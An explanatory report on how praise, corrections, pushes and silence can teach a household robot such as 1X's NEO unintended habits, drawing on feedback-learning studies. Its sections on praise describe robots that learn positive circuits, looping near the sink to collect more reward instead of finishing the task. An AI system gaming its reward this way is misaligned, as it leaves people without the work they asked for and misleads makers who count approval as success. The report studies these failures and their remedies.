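# How user corrections and feedback signals can teach a deployed household robot the wrong behaviour

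## How a household robot takes in feedback and where it keeps what it learns

A household robot moves about a home and handles the things in it, carrying cups, loading the dishwasher and folding shirts. It works among objects and people its maker has never seen, whereas a factory robot repeats a movement in a space that engineers have arranged for it. No maker can train a household robot for every kitchen in advance, so some companies intend their robots to keep learning after delivery, from the people who live with them and from staff who steer them remotely.

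A household robot learns from feedback. When someone says "no", pushes the robot's arm aside or does the job again by hand, software uses that event to change how the robot behaves next time. Almost any such event is consistent with more than one lesson, so the robot can learn one that nobody meant to teach.

In an imagined household, Ana and Ben live with their five-year-old and a grandmother, and every evening a robot loads the dishwasher, puts the leftovers in the fridge and wipes the counter. Ana cooks and has firm views about where things go. Ben gets home late and wants the room empty. The grandmother keeps a blue cup beside the kettle and drinks from it until bedtime, and the child talks to the robot more than anyone else. One evening the robot lifts the blue cup and Ana says "no". She may mean that this cup should stay where it is, that the counter is off limits until bedtime, that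 the grip looked unsafe, or only that the robot was blocking the fridge, or she may have been talking to the child.

### Home robots in late 2026

The main case is NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot that is 168 cm tall and weighs about 30 kg. Its maker, 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month.

1X appears not to have delivered any NEO robots to customers by early November 2026. On 30 April, 1X (2026) announced that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full-scale production, that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", and that it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. The target is the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026) still described NEO as upcoming in *Your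 Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*. Demand is also uncertain. 1X says it sold more than 10,000 units, its whole first-year capacity, in five days, but those buyers had paid only a refundable $200 deposit, according to the Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* from SMARTmania.

Sources differ on what the robot can do alone. In *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch post, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night, and that it would learn more skills with use. 1X's product page, *NEO*, describes what early owners get as "basic autonomy". SMARTmania reports that cooking will be off limits at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a task that takes more than 30 seconds is probably too much for the robot alone.

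Independent tests are few and show weaker performance. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025. According to the passage in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025), the robot nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, and a person with a VR headset was controlling it. DroneXL (2025) adds that NEO needed over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes, and that it did none of the tasks by itself. The test is a year old, a long time in this field, and 1X has since introduced what it calls a world model, which generates a short video of the task done correctly and then converts the video into movements. When 1X announced the model, it claimed that NEO was starting to learn on its own. SMARTmania is more reserved, reporting that demonstration videos show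 NEO ironing a shirt and scrubbing a plate, but that pouring remains difficult and five seconds of movement take twelve seconds of computation. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes capable hands with touch sensing but judges that reliable autonomy for everyday chores is still missing. The robot in Ana and Ben's home, which clears the kitchen unaided every evening, is far more capable than anything Stern saw.

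When NEO cannot do a chore, its owner can book a session with what 1X calls an Expert, an employee in the United States who wears a VR headset and controls the robot remotely. According to SMARTmania, the Expert can connect only at the time the owner sets and after the owner admits them by voice or phone, and lit rings at the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. BGR reports that the Expert can hear the room as well as see it. 1X promises to blur people in the video, and owners can mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a phone and a headset.

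Each Expert session completes a chore and also produces training data, which 1X openly wants. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern, as quoted by DroneXL. In published answers to buyers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X says that data from real tasks goes into NEO's "base intelligence", that it neither builds a profile of the owner nor sells the data, and that owners "can always opt out". DroneXL reported that anyone taking delivery in 2026 must accept operators who see inside the home, whereas SMARTmania reports that the robot works without data sharing. These reports can both be true, because an owner who refuses every session keeps a working robot that can do only the basic tasks. Even then, according to SMARTmania, NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's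 servers to finish a job, though 1X says it does not store that data.

Other makers are no further along in private homes. Elon Musk expects to fix the remaining faults in Tesla's humanoid Optimus by the end of 2027 and only then to supply outside customers, at first mostly in industry, according to the Russian-language article *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). The Chinese maker Unitree tells buyers that most tasks will need remote operation, BGR reports. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes a San Francisco company, Tau Robotics, that charges $60 an hour to bring a humanoid to a customer's home and have it clean. The same article cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or projects that gather training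 data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*, no manufacturer has yet definitively answered whether a general-purpose robot can handle the variety of work in a private home well enough that people will pay for it.

There is almost no public evidence yet on how a robot's behaviour drifts over months in a paying customer's home. Most of what researchers know about feedback going wrong comes from laboratories, simulations and related technologies.

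### Policy, reward and feature

A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns camera images and spoken words into movements. In current robots, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to improve the robot's movements. NEO's policy is a model that 1X calls Redwood, which controls walking and hand movements together.

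"Better" needs a measure. Many learning methods use a reward, a number that the learning tries to increase and that stands in for what people want. Engineers often build the reward out of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup across the kitchen and its reward has two features, the cup's height above the table in centimetres (h) and the length of the trip in seconds (t):

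reward = −a × h − b × t

The weights a and b set how much each feature counts. A low, slow route might keep the cup at 10 cm and take 12 seconds, while a high, quick one keeps it at 30 cm and takes 6. With both weights at 1, the low route scores −22 and the high route −36, so the robot carries the cup low. Suppose Ben complains a few times that the robot is slow, and the learning raises b to 5. The low route now scores −70 and the high route −60, so the robot carries the cup high. Ben said nothing about height and would probably not have wanted a full cup 30 cm above the table, but his complaints about speed changed the height too. This is unintended learning, a change in behaviour that the person giving the feedback did not mean to cause.

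The formula also has no term for whether the cup is hot or whether the grandmother has finished with it. If Ana objects for one of those reasons, the robot will adjust the term for height or the one for time instead, because those are the only terms it can adjust.

Some robots have no explicit reward. Their policies can learn by imitation, with training that pulls the robot's movements towards those of a human operator, so the operator's habits take the place of a reward. If the operator always stacks bowls on the left, the robot learns to do that too.

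### Four kinds of feedback

Evaluative feedback is a judgement on the robot's behaviour, such as a thumbs-up, "good" or "no". It takes a second to give, and even a small child can do it. The robot can learn from it that something pleased or displeased somebody, but not what it should have done instead. Often the robot can't even tell which of its last dozen movements the person meant.

A correction changes what the robot is doing. Ana presses the arm down to make it carry the cup lower, says "slower" while it moves, or takes control and steers it herself for a while, which is a takeover. An Expert session is also a takeover, done from another building. Corrections give the robot more information than judgements because they contain at least a direction and sometimes a full example of the movement. But they don't include the reason, and different reasons call for different behaviour later.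 Ana may have pushed the arm down because the cup was full, because she dislikes fast movements near her face, or because the arm was in her way when she wanted to reach the tap.

An instruction is a request in words, usually given before the robot starts, such as "glasses go on the top rack". Owners of NEO will give many of these through the app, as a list of chores with times. An instruction states the goal more clearly than a push does, but people leave out whatever seems obvious to them, above all the exceptions and how long the instruction applies. When Ana says "Leave everything on the counter" on the evening of a birthday party, she means only that evening, but she doesn't say so.

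Implicit feedback is behaviour that the robot's software treats as a judgement although nobody offered it as one. For example, the grandmother washes her cup again after the dishwasher has run, Ben asks for the same thing twice, or nobody says anything for a week. Such signals are attractive to a maker because they take no effort from people and arrive all day. They are also the most doubtful kind of feedback, because there may have been no judgement at all. The grandmother may have found a stain, or she may have a long-standing habit of washing that cup by hand every night. Silence can mean that the household is satisfied or that everyone was out.

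In a real kitchen, different kinds of feedback arrive together. When Ana catches the arm and says "no, top rack", she gives a judgement, a correction and an instruction within two seconds, and her irritation is a possible fourth signal. NEO has ways to receive most of these. 1X describes a voice interface, a phone app and a response to gestures and facial expressions. Jang and colleagues describe a function that recognises when someone is addressing the robot, which would help with a "no" meant for the child. The company is much less specific about what happens afterwards. It presents Expert sessions as teaching, but does not state in the launch post or the product page's feature list whether a push or a spoken "no" from the owner has any lasting effect.

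### Three places for a lesson

Suppose the robot's software has worked out correctly that the blue cup stays by the kettle until bedtime. That lesson has to go somewhere.

A correction can become a stored preference, a readable note or setting such as "blue cup: leave by kettle until 9 pm". The policy does not change. Instead, the software checks the note each time the robot clears the counter, so how well the lesson works depends on the note's wording and the robot's ability to recognise the cup.

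The lesson can instead be stored in the parameters of one robot's copy of the policy. The robot's own computer, or a server dedicated to that robot, trains this copy further on what happened in the kitchen, which changes the parameters slightly. This leaves no written note about a blue cup. The method suits lessons that are hard to put into words, such as how firmly to grip the grandmother's thin glasses. But the same parameters also control the robot's other movements, so training it to handle the glasses can change those movements too.

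Or the lesson can go to the maker, which uses it to train the fleet model, the shared policy installed on every unit. In this case the maker trains on data from many homes, so Ana's correction slightly affects how robots behave in other people's kitchens, and their corrections slightly affect how her robot behaves.

| Where the lesson sits | When behaviour changes | Who can inspect it | How to reverse it |
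|---|---|---|---|
| Stored preference | At the next task | The owner, if the maker provides a list | Edit or delete the note |
| Parameters on one unit | After enough examples and a training run | Nobody can read it; people can only watch what the robot does | Restore an earlier copy, which also discards later lessons |
| Fleet model | With the next software update | The maker, by running tests; the owner cannot | The maker returns units to an earlier version or retrains |

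A single event can leave traces in more than one of these places. If Ana deletes the note about the cup after a recording of the same evening has been used in fleet training, the robot may keep some of the habit, and she will have no entry left to delete. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that training on a household's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". Opting out of data sharing stops the collection of new data for training but does not by itself remove what the model learned from earlier data.

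1X does not disclose which of the three NEO uses for a household's corrections, so the answer has to be inferred from hints. The fleet model plays a part. Jang and colleagues write that NEO's abilities grow "with every software update", and SMARTmania reports that each Expert session improves the base model. NEO also has something like stored preferences. 1X advertises a Memory feature that retains information to personalise the experience, though the launch post's examples are all conversational, such as grocery lists, birthdays and progress in language lessons. 1X does not say in either description whether Memory can hold a rule about a cup, or whether the owner can read the entries. There is no definite evidence that parameters change on the individual robot. The statement "With continued use, NEO learns and unlocks new capabilities" fits that kind of learning and ordinary updates equally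 well.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers website visitors, customers and job applicants, but has no provision on camera footage, sensor readings or corrections that a robot collects. Separate terms for owners may exist, or may come with the first deliveries. The remedy for a mistaken lesson depends on whether it is stored in a list on the phone or in a model in California, and a buyer cannot know which until such terms are public.

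### What counts as wrong behaviour

This report is about behaviour that a robot learns from feedback. Such behaviour is wrong if it departs from what the person giving the feedback meant or from what other people in the home may reasonably expect, or if it is unsafe. A robot that drops a glass because its fingers are wet has failed, but feedback did not teach it to do that.

The birthday party is a clear example of the first departure. Ana wanted the counter left alone for one evening, but a week later the robot is still leaving raw chicken out, which fits what she said but not what she meant.

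Cases are harder to judge when the robot has understood the feedback perfectly. Ben wants an empty counter and praises the robot whenever it puts the blue cup in the dishwasher, and the robot correctly learns that he wants this. The grandmother, who said nothing because nobody asked her, comes back to find her tea gone. She has a fair claim that in her own kitchen a half-full cup is hers until she has finished with it. That part of the definition depends heavily on the word "reasonably", and people in one home will sometimes disagree about what it covers.

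What a user sincerely wants can be unsafe. The child says "good robot!" when the robot hands over a kitchen knife, and means it. Ana, in a hurry, tells the robot to carry a pan of hot oil past the child's chair, and the robot stops and refuses. A maker who judged the robot only by the speaker's wishes would count handing over the knife as a success and refusing to carry the oil as a fault.

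## What a thumbs-up or a "no" tells the robot

When Ana says "no" over the blue cup, the robot's software has to detect the feedback, identify which movement she meant, interpret what "no" means for that movement, and then adjust the policy. An error at any step carries through to the end, so the final adjustment can be mathematically correct and still teach the robot something Ana never intended.

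### Noticing the feedback

Most talk in a kitchen has nothing to do with the robot. Even when someone addresses it, the software has to recognise the form of the signal, such as a word, a smile or a button press, and then work out what the person intended. Broekens, in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, treats intention as a separate problem because people who teach robots mix feedback on what has just happened with guidance about what should happen next. If Ana says "good, good" while the arm moves towards the right cupboard, she may be encouraging it to continue, in which case software that treats her words as a rating of the last half-second misinterprets them. Broekens also describes MINERVA, a museum guide robot of the 1990s that used the number of people present as its learning signal. A home robot with that signal would treat a five-year-old following it from room to room as steady approval.

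In *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (2020), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues measured how mistakes in detecting a person's disapproval affect a robot's learning. At the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), eight people gestured left, right or forward to a robot arm, which had to learn which movement belonged to which gesture. After about 30 trials, they added an upward gesture. Each person wore a cap of electrodes that recorded the brain response that occurs when someone sees an action go wrong, so nobody had to press a button to judge the arm. The software gave the arm a reward of −0.25 if it detected that response and +1 if it did not, so a missed objection was treated as praise and counted four times as much as a detected one.

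When the arm started without examples, it chose the wrong movement in about 32% of trials, and the detector missed on average 37% of those mistakes. With a few correct examples to start from, the figures were about 13% and 29%. Kim and colleagues conclude that missed objections did more damage than false alarms, and in the runs without examples they report a correlation of 0.93 between the number of misses and the number of wrong movements. That correlation overstates the case because the detector can only miss an objection when the arm has made a mistake, so a run with more mistakes automatically produces more misses. The share of mistakes that the detector missed is a fairer measure. Its correlation with wrong movements was 0.71 without starting examples, but with them it was 0.21, which is not statistically significant. Everyone also did the easier condition first, so tiredness may have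 made the detector worse in the harder one. Even without electrodes, any robot that treats the lack of a detected complaint as approval will record some complaints as approval.

The sensor that read the gestures also made mistakes in about 6% of trials. In one trial, the participant gestured left, but the sensor recorded "right" and the arm moved right. The participant objected, the detector correctly picked up the objection, and the software learned that moving right is the wrong response to a gesture for right. In two other trials of the same run, the sensor misread the gesture and the detector missed the objection, so the two errors cancelled out.

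The same can happen with speech. Ana says "top rack", the software transcribes it as "bottom rack", the robot puts the glass on the bottom rack and Ana says "no". The robot learns to avoid the bottom rack when someone asks for it, even though Ana gave the right feedback and the software transcribed her "no" correctly. Kim and colleagues traced their cases by comparing film of the participants' hands with the sensor's log. A maker that keeps only the transcript could not find the fault.

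### Matching a "no" to a movement

Credit assignment means working out which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to. Suppose the robot spends one second lifting the blue cup and 0.6 seconds swinging it towards the dishwasher, then slows down because the grandmother is crossing its path. Ana objects to the lifting, but she says "no" two seconds after the robot began, while it is slowing down.

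*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as the typical delay between an event and a person's feedback on it. A designer might therefore spread the blame evenly over that window, which here runs from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. The swing gets two thirds of the blame, slowing down gets one third and lifting the cup gets none. If this happens often enough, the robot becomes less likely to slow down for the grandmother and lifts her cup as readily as before.

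No single delay suits every robot. MacGlashan and colleagues developed COACH, a method that adjusts a policy directly from praise and criticism. They set its delay to 0.2 seconds for a small wheeled robot whose trainer used a game controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) applied COACH to another task with other trainers, where it needed a delay of just over one second. A spoken "no" probably takes longer than a button press, because the person has to say it and the software has to recognise it.

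Designers can also apply feedback to earlier actions. COACH keeps an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions in which older ones count for less. On the wheeled robot, the trace for the trainer's ordinary +1 and −1 buttons faded by half about every half-second, while the trace for a special +4 button took nearly four minutes to fade by half. The long trace let the trainer praise a whole sequence of movements at once. It would be a poor choice for Ana's "no", because the penalty would apply to the lifting and to almost everything else the robot had done since she came into the kitchen.

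Repetition corrects some of these errors. Over many evenings, lifting the cup will come before Ana's "no" more regularly than the grandmother's crossing does, and the misplaced blame will average out. But it won't if the robot always slows down after lifting a cup, because the two actions then always appear together in the data. There may also be too few repetitions, since Ana may object to the cup only three times before she starts moving it out of reach herself.

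### Praise as something to collect

Once the software has matched praise to a movement, it still needs a rule for interpreting that praise. A common rule in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, and the discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much less. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on.

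Suppose the robot is holding a plate three steps from the sink. Ana says "good" at each step forward, worth +1, and tuts at each step back, worth −0.5. Once the plate is in the sink, the job ends and so does the praise. With γ at 0.9, the two plans are worth:

finishing: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

going forward and back for ever: 1 − 0.45 + 0.81 − 0.36 + … = 2.89

The robot dawdles, and its best plan is to take two steps forward and then go back and forth in front of the sink, which is worth 3.61. With γ at 0.5, finishing is worth 1.75 and dawdling 1.00, so the robot puts the plate in the sink. Above a γ of about 0.82, turning back one step short of the sink is worth more than finishing.

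Ana could prevent this by penalising a step back as much as she rewards a step forward, but few people give feedback so evenly. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) examined the records of 46 people who had taught programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill, and found that 45 had given more positive reward than negative. Eight of the Tetris trainers had praised more than they criticised even though their programs could not clear ten lines in a game. Knox and Stone also report an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) in which 16 of 18 people gave more praise than criticism during the first quarter of training, when the learner was generally at its worst.

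Knox and Stone call a loop that earns more praise than criticism a positive circuit. To see how often people create one, they hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to teach a simulated robot the way to some water in a maze of 30 squares. The workers had one key for reward and one for punishment, and the researchers varied γ between groups. Robots with a γ of 0, which consider only the next reward, learned the route far more reliably than robots with a γ of 1, which value distant rewards as highly as immediate ones. The rewards taught by 35 of the 42 trainers contained a positive circuit, which would keep a robot with a γ of 1 from ever reaching the water. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded had created one, so a household that mostly criticises its robot can also teach it to loop.

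The total reward does not reveal the problem. Knox and Stone took the rewards that 19 trainers had taught in the car task and had a program maximise them with different values of γ. For all 19 trainers, the program collected more predicted reward per attempt with γ at 1 than with γ at 0, but with γ at 1 it performed as badly as the test allowed. These trainers had taught a program that looked only at immediate reward, so they might have pressed the keys differently for one that planned ahead. In the maze experiment, where trainers did teach a program that planned ahead, agents that never reached the goal also tended to have more generous trainers. A maker that measured success by counting thumbs-up could therefore mistake a robot that fails in this way for its best one.

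### Praise as a comment on what the robot usually does

Praise can also mean "that was better than what you usually do". The mathematical term for this comparison is the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the robot usually does there

Suppose a step forward with the plate is worth 1 to Ana and a step back is worth −0.5, counting everything that follows from each step. When the robot does each half the time, its usual behaviour is worth 0.25, so a step forward is 0.75 better than usual and a step back is 0.75 worse. When it steps forward nine times in ten, its usual behaviour is worth 0.85, so a step forward is only 0.15 better than usual, while a step back is 1.35 worse.

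COACH treats feedback as an estimate of this advantage. After each comment it changes the policy's parameters like this:

change = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The robot doesn't add up praise over time, so it can't gain by going back and forth, and Ana's feedback always leads it to prefer going forward. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges to a stable policy if the feedback equals the advantage exactly. Someone who is cooking would find it hard to give feedback that precise.

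MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge a learner against its usual behaviour. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For two rounds, one group saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round every dog took the safe detour, and the participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that round was the same for every group, but it tended to earn praise after bad behaviour and punishment otherwise. Its average rating was 9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross the green squares, −18.3 from people who had already seen the detour and −10.8 from people who had seen the best route.

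This shows that people judge by a moving standard, but their ratings fit the advantage only roughly. A dog that does what it always does has an advantage of zero, so people should have left the slider in the middle. Instead they punished it at least as much as a good dog that had got worse. They were probably also judging it against the instruction, "as fast as possible". Ratings within each group also varied widely.

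The standard is also the person's own expectation of the robot, which can be out of date. Ben comes home late and has not watched the robot practise all week. If he last saw it drop cutlery, he will praise a clumsy but successful attempt even though the robot now usually does better, and COACH will make the clumsy version more likely.

Other experiments support the broader point that people use feedback to comment on actions. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a virtual animal-training task to distinguish teachers who expect the animal to maximise reward from those who are commenting on its actions. Participants behaved more like commentators, both when they judged single actions and when they taught an animal over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues make the same point in the title of their paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments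 as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

People seem to understand punishment from each other in a similar way. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates something. If that carries over to robots, a quiet "no" from the grandmother may be as serious as a shout from Ana, and software that scales the penalty with loudness would give the grandmother's objection too little weight.

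### Silence, encouragement and fading praise

Most of the robot's movements get no reaction, and designers have treated this silence in different ways. In COACH, the robot learns nothing from silence. In Knox and Stone's maze, the robot learned from every step, and a step without a key press counted as a reward of zero. Under that rule, a movement Ana used to praise loses value when she stops reacting to it. In the DFKI experiment, silence counted as full approval.

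A more careful approach is to learn what a particular person's silence means. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, SABL, a method by Loftin and colleagues, includes estimates of how often a trainer gives explicit praise or criticism. Suppose half of the robot's movements are correct. Ana objects to 80% of mistakes and comments on 10% of correct movements, so if she says nothing, there is an 82% probability that the last movement was correct. Ben objects to 10% of mistakes and praises 60% of correct movements, so if he says nothing, the probability is 31%. If nobody is in the kitchen, the probability stays at 50%, because silence then gives the robot no information.

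These estimates also go out of date. After a long day, Ana may object to only 20% of mistakes, so when she stays silent there is only a 53% chance that the robot acted correctly. Software that still assumes she objects at her usual rate would treat her tired silence as approval. To learn anything from silence, the robot has to know who is in the room and whether that person is watching. Without that information, COACH's rule is the safest, though it slows learning.

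Encouragement causes the opposite problem, because people say "good" when nothing good has happened. The Tetris trainers who praised hopeless play may have been cheering their programs on. The child in Ana and Ben's home says "good robot" when the robot drops a spoon and picks it up again, and says it three times because it is fun. Repetition strengthens the feedback in some of these systems. Knox and Stone told their trainers that pressing the key faster made the feedback stronger, and COACH adds up signals given in quick succession. Reading praise as a comment doesn't help here, because the comment is wrong, and COACH would make dropping the spoon more likely. Software that ignored all the child's feedback would also ignore "stop, that hurts". A better design would take criticism from anyone but count praise only when there is also some sign that the job went well, though it would still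 accept praise for a counter that only looks clean.

Praise also becomes rarer as training goes on. Earlier studies had observed this, and MacGlashan and colleagues give two plausible explanations. The trainer may be tired, or may have come to expect the good behaviour and stopped remarking on it. The advantage captures the second explanation. In the plate example, praise for a step forward shrinks from 0.75 to 0.15 as the robot improves. But a robot that learns how much praise to expect can conclude instead that the behaviour has become worse.

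MacGlashan and colleagues produced this error on purpose with TAMER, an older method by Knox and Stone. TAMER predicts how much reward a person would give for each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction. The trainer wanted a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer used a rapid burst of rewards to teach it to stay, then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for that, it drove forward. The single reward was so much less than the earlier burst that it lowered the prediction for staying below the one for driving. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

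The same team used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER worked only for the simpler ones. But the evidence is thin, because the trainer was one of the researchers, the robot had only five possible movements, and the team set up the unlearning case to make the fault appear. That case shows that one word of praise can undo a lesson, but not how often this would happen in a home.

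### Symptoms at home and their remedies

A robot that carries a plate to the sink and backs away again, or wipes one patch of the counter over and over, may have learned a positive circuit. The simplest remedy is a low γ, so that the robot acts mainly for the next bit of praise. But a low γ also makes the robot less likely to reach its goal when the usual route is blocked, as Knox and Stone found in another version of the maze. They blocked the route after training and checked whether the robots could still find the water. Of 19 successfully trained robots with a γ of 0.99, nine found it. With a γ of 0.9, one of 14 did, and with anything lower, none did. The robots with a low γ had learned a series of steps, while some of those with a high γ had learned where the water was. A household robot needs the second kind of learning because chairs often get left in its way.

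The far-sighted robots could learn only because Knox and Stone had removed the end of the task, so a robot that reached the water went straight back to the start and could earn more praise. Robots in the maze then succeeded about equally often at every γ below 1. With plates, if the robot can begin on the next one at once, going forward every time is worth 10 with γ at 0.9, against 2.89 for dawdling. This change helps less when the robot can't recalculate the value of every possible situation, as it could with the maze's 30 squares. When Knox and Stone used a planner that concentrated on squares near the robot, the typical robot took 250 steps to reach the water for the first time instead of 70. A home has vastly more situations than their maze, so a maker is probably better off treating praise as a comment on what the robot just did and leaving long-range planning to a separate goal such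 as "all plates in the dishwasher".

A robot can stall because it counts silence as approval. If every second without a complaint earns +1, the robot can keep earning reward by standing by the fridge with a cup in its hand. Frequent criticism can also make a reward-maximizing robot stall, because it can lose reward only by moving. The remedy is to treat silence as neutral and apply a small penalty for time.

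Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, used such a penalty, −1 for each ordinary action, in a system that also checks feedback against results. Their filter, REPaIR, checks how well earlier attempts with the same action and feedback turned out, then keeps, ignores or reverses the feedback. In simulation, they compared three learning methods with and without the filter at six levels of feedback quality. With the filter, two of the methods did as well or better at five of the levels, and the third did so at all six. They also had a real arm learn to grasp a cup, with an object detector in place of a human critic. The arm could check its own success because a gripper that closes completely has missed the cup. The filter depends on a correct measure of success. A robot can check whether a glass is in the rack, but it has no sensor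 for whether the grandmother has finished her tea, and in that case a filter of this kind might reverse her "no".

If a robot does a chore well for weeks and then gets worse without any complaints, it may have unlearned the behaviour as people praised it less. Its maker can check the logs to see whether praise declined in the weeks before the change. The maker can fix this by using an update rule in which mild praise can only strengthen a behaviour, as in COACH, or by stopping the robot from learning about a chore once it does the chore reliably. If the robot stops learning, the household needs an easy way to restart it when its wishes change.

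Some robots might finish a task and then stand facing the nearest person. Credit assignment alone can cause this. People tend to say "well done" after the plate is in the rack, when the robot has already stopped moving, so a credit window of less than a second rewards the robot for standing still near someone. The designer can avoid this by crediting end-of-task praise to the whole task, using a longer eligibility trace or a thumbs-up button in the app that names the chore. A user can test for the habit by leaving the kitchen. If the robot then goes straight on to the next plate, it has learned to wait when someone is there.

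## Learning from a push, a takeover or a spoken correction

Suppose Ana stops talking and presses the robot's arm down because it is carrying tea from the kettle to the table higher than she likes. Most robots that work close to people give way to such a push and return to their planned path as soon as the person lets go. Engineers call this impedance control, and it feels as if springs tied the arm to its path. It is safe, but Ana would have to hold the arm down all the way to the table and do the same with the next cup.

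In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treated a push as evidence that the robot's reward is wrong, and had the robot learn from it during the task. In their first experiment, ten people corrected an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They needed less force and less time with the learning arm than with impedance control, and rated how well it understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7. But they did not find the learning arm more predictable, and although they could tell that it had learned something, they could not always tell what. One participant said that after a hard push it would "seem to fall into another mode".

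### From a push to a new weight

The software first has to turn one push into a whole path that Ana might have wanted. Losey and colleagues keep the ends of the planned path in place, move the point the person pushed, and shift the neighbouring points smoothly with it. Suppose the path runs 30 cm above the table and Ana's push lowers its midpoint by 10 cm. Five evenly spaced points along the path are then at 30, 25, 20, 25 and 30 cm.

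Next, the software measures the features of both paths and changes the weight of each feature in proportion to the difference:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on corrected path − feature on planned path)

The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much one push counts. Suppose the reward has two features, "near table" and "near person", each with a weight of 0 at first, and α is 0.5. Ana pushes the cup towards the table, but she is reaching across from her chair and drags it towards herself as well. The corrected path scores 0.6 higher on "near table" and 0.3 higher on "near person", so the weights become:

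near table: 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

near person: 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Ana wanted the robot to hold the cup lower, but it also learned to come close to her. Suppose it now has two low routes. The direct one scores 0.9 on "near table" and 0.2 on "near person". The other swings past her chair and scores 0.9 and 0.8, but its total is reduced by 0.05 for the extra distance. With the learned weights, the direct route totals 0.30 and the detour 0.34, so the robot takes the longer route and passes closer to her.

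She can undo this by pushing the arm away, but that push, like the last, also changes a weight she didn't mean to change. If it lowers "near person" by 0.3 and also lifts the arm, lowering "near table" by 0.2, the weights become 0 and 0.20. The robot no longer prefers to be near her, but it has lost a third of what she taught it about height, so she presses the arm down again. From across the kitchen, Ben would see a robot that needs constant correction, although some of Ana's pushes only repair the effects of earlier ones.

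Mistakes spread this way because the method changes the reward as well as the path. After each push, the robot replans the rest of the trip with the new weights, which is normally an advantage. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections, fewer than it needed when it only kept the bent path. If someone corrects a robot to move lower over one table, it will also move lower over the next. For the same reason, a robot that has wrongly learned to come close to Ana may also come close to the child.

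### Updating only the largest change

Losey and colleagues call the rule above all-at-once learning because it updates the weight of every feature that a push changes. Their alternative, one-at-a-time learning, updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, on the assumption that each push is meant to correct a single feature. In Ana's case, "near table" rises to 0.30 and "near person" stays at 0. This makes the direct route worth 0.27 and the detour 0.22, so the robot keeps its distance.

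The researchers compared the two rules in a simulation in which a robot carried coffee and a simulated person wanted it lower. They programmed this person to push imprecisely and to pull the cup towards their own body by accident. The person corrected the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps with all-at-once learning and 3.56 with one-at-a-time learning. When the simulated person pushed precisely, the two rules gave the same result. The researchers chose the size and direction of the error, so the simulation shows that accidental pulls can make extra work for a person, but not how often real people make them.

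One-at-a-time learning fails when the change Ana meant is the smaller one. Suppose the height is fine and she wants the robot to bring the cup closer. She pulls the arm towards her, but the weight of her hand also pushes it down. The changes are again 0.6 for "near table" and 0.3 for "near person". The robot raises the weight for "near table" to 0.30 and leaves "near person" unchanged, so it stops lower but no closer to her. If she pulls the same way again, the wrong weight rises further. All-at-once learning would at least have raised the weight for "near person" by 0.15.

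The largest change also depends on how the designer scales the features. If the height feature covers a range of 30 cm, lowering the cup by 18 cm is a change of 0.6. If it covers 90 cm, the same movement is a change of only 0.2, so "near person" becomes the largest change at 0.3 and the robot learns a different lesson from the same push. Losey and colleagues scale their features to be equally sensitive, which is manageable with two or three features.

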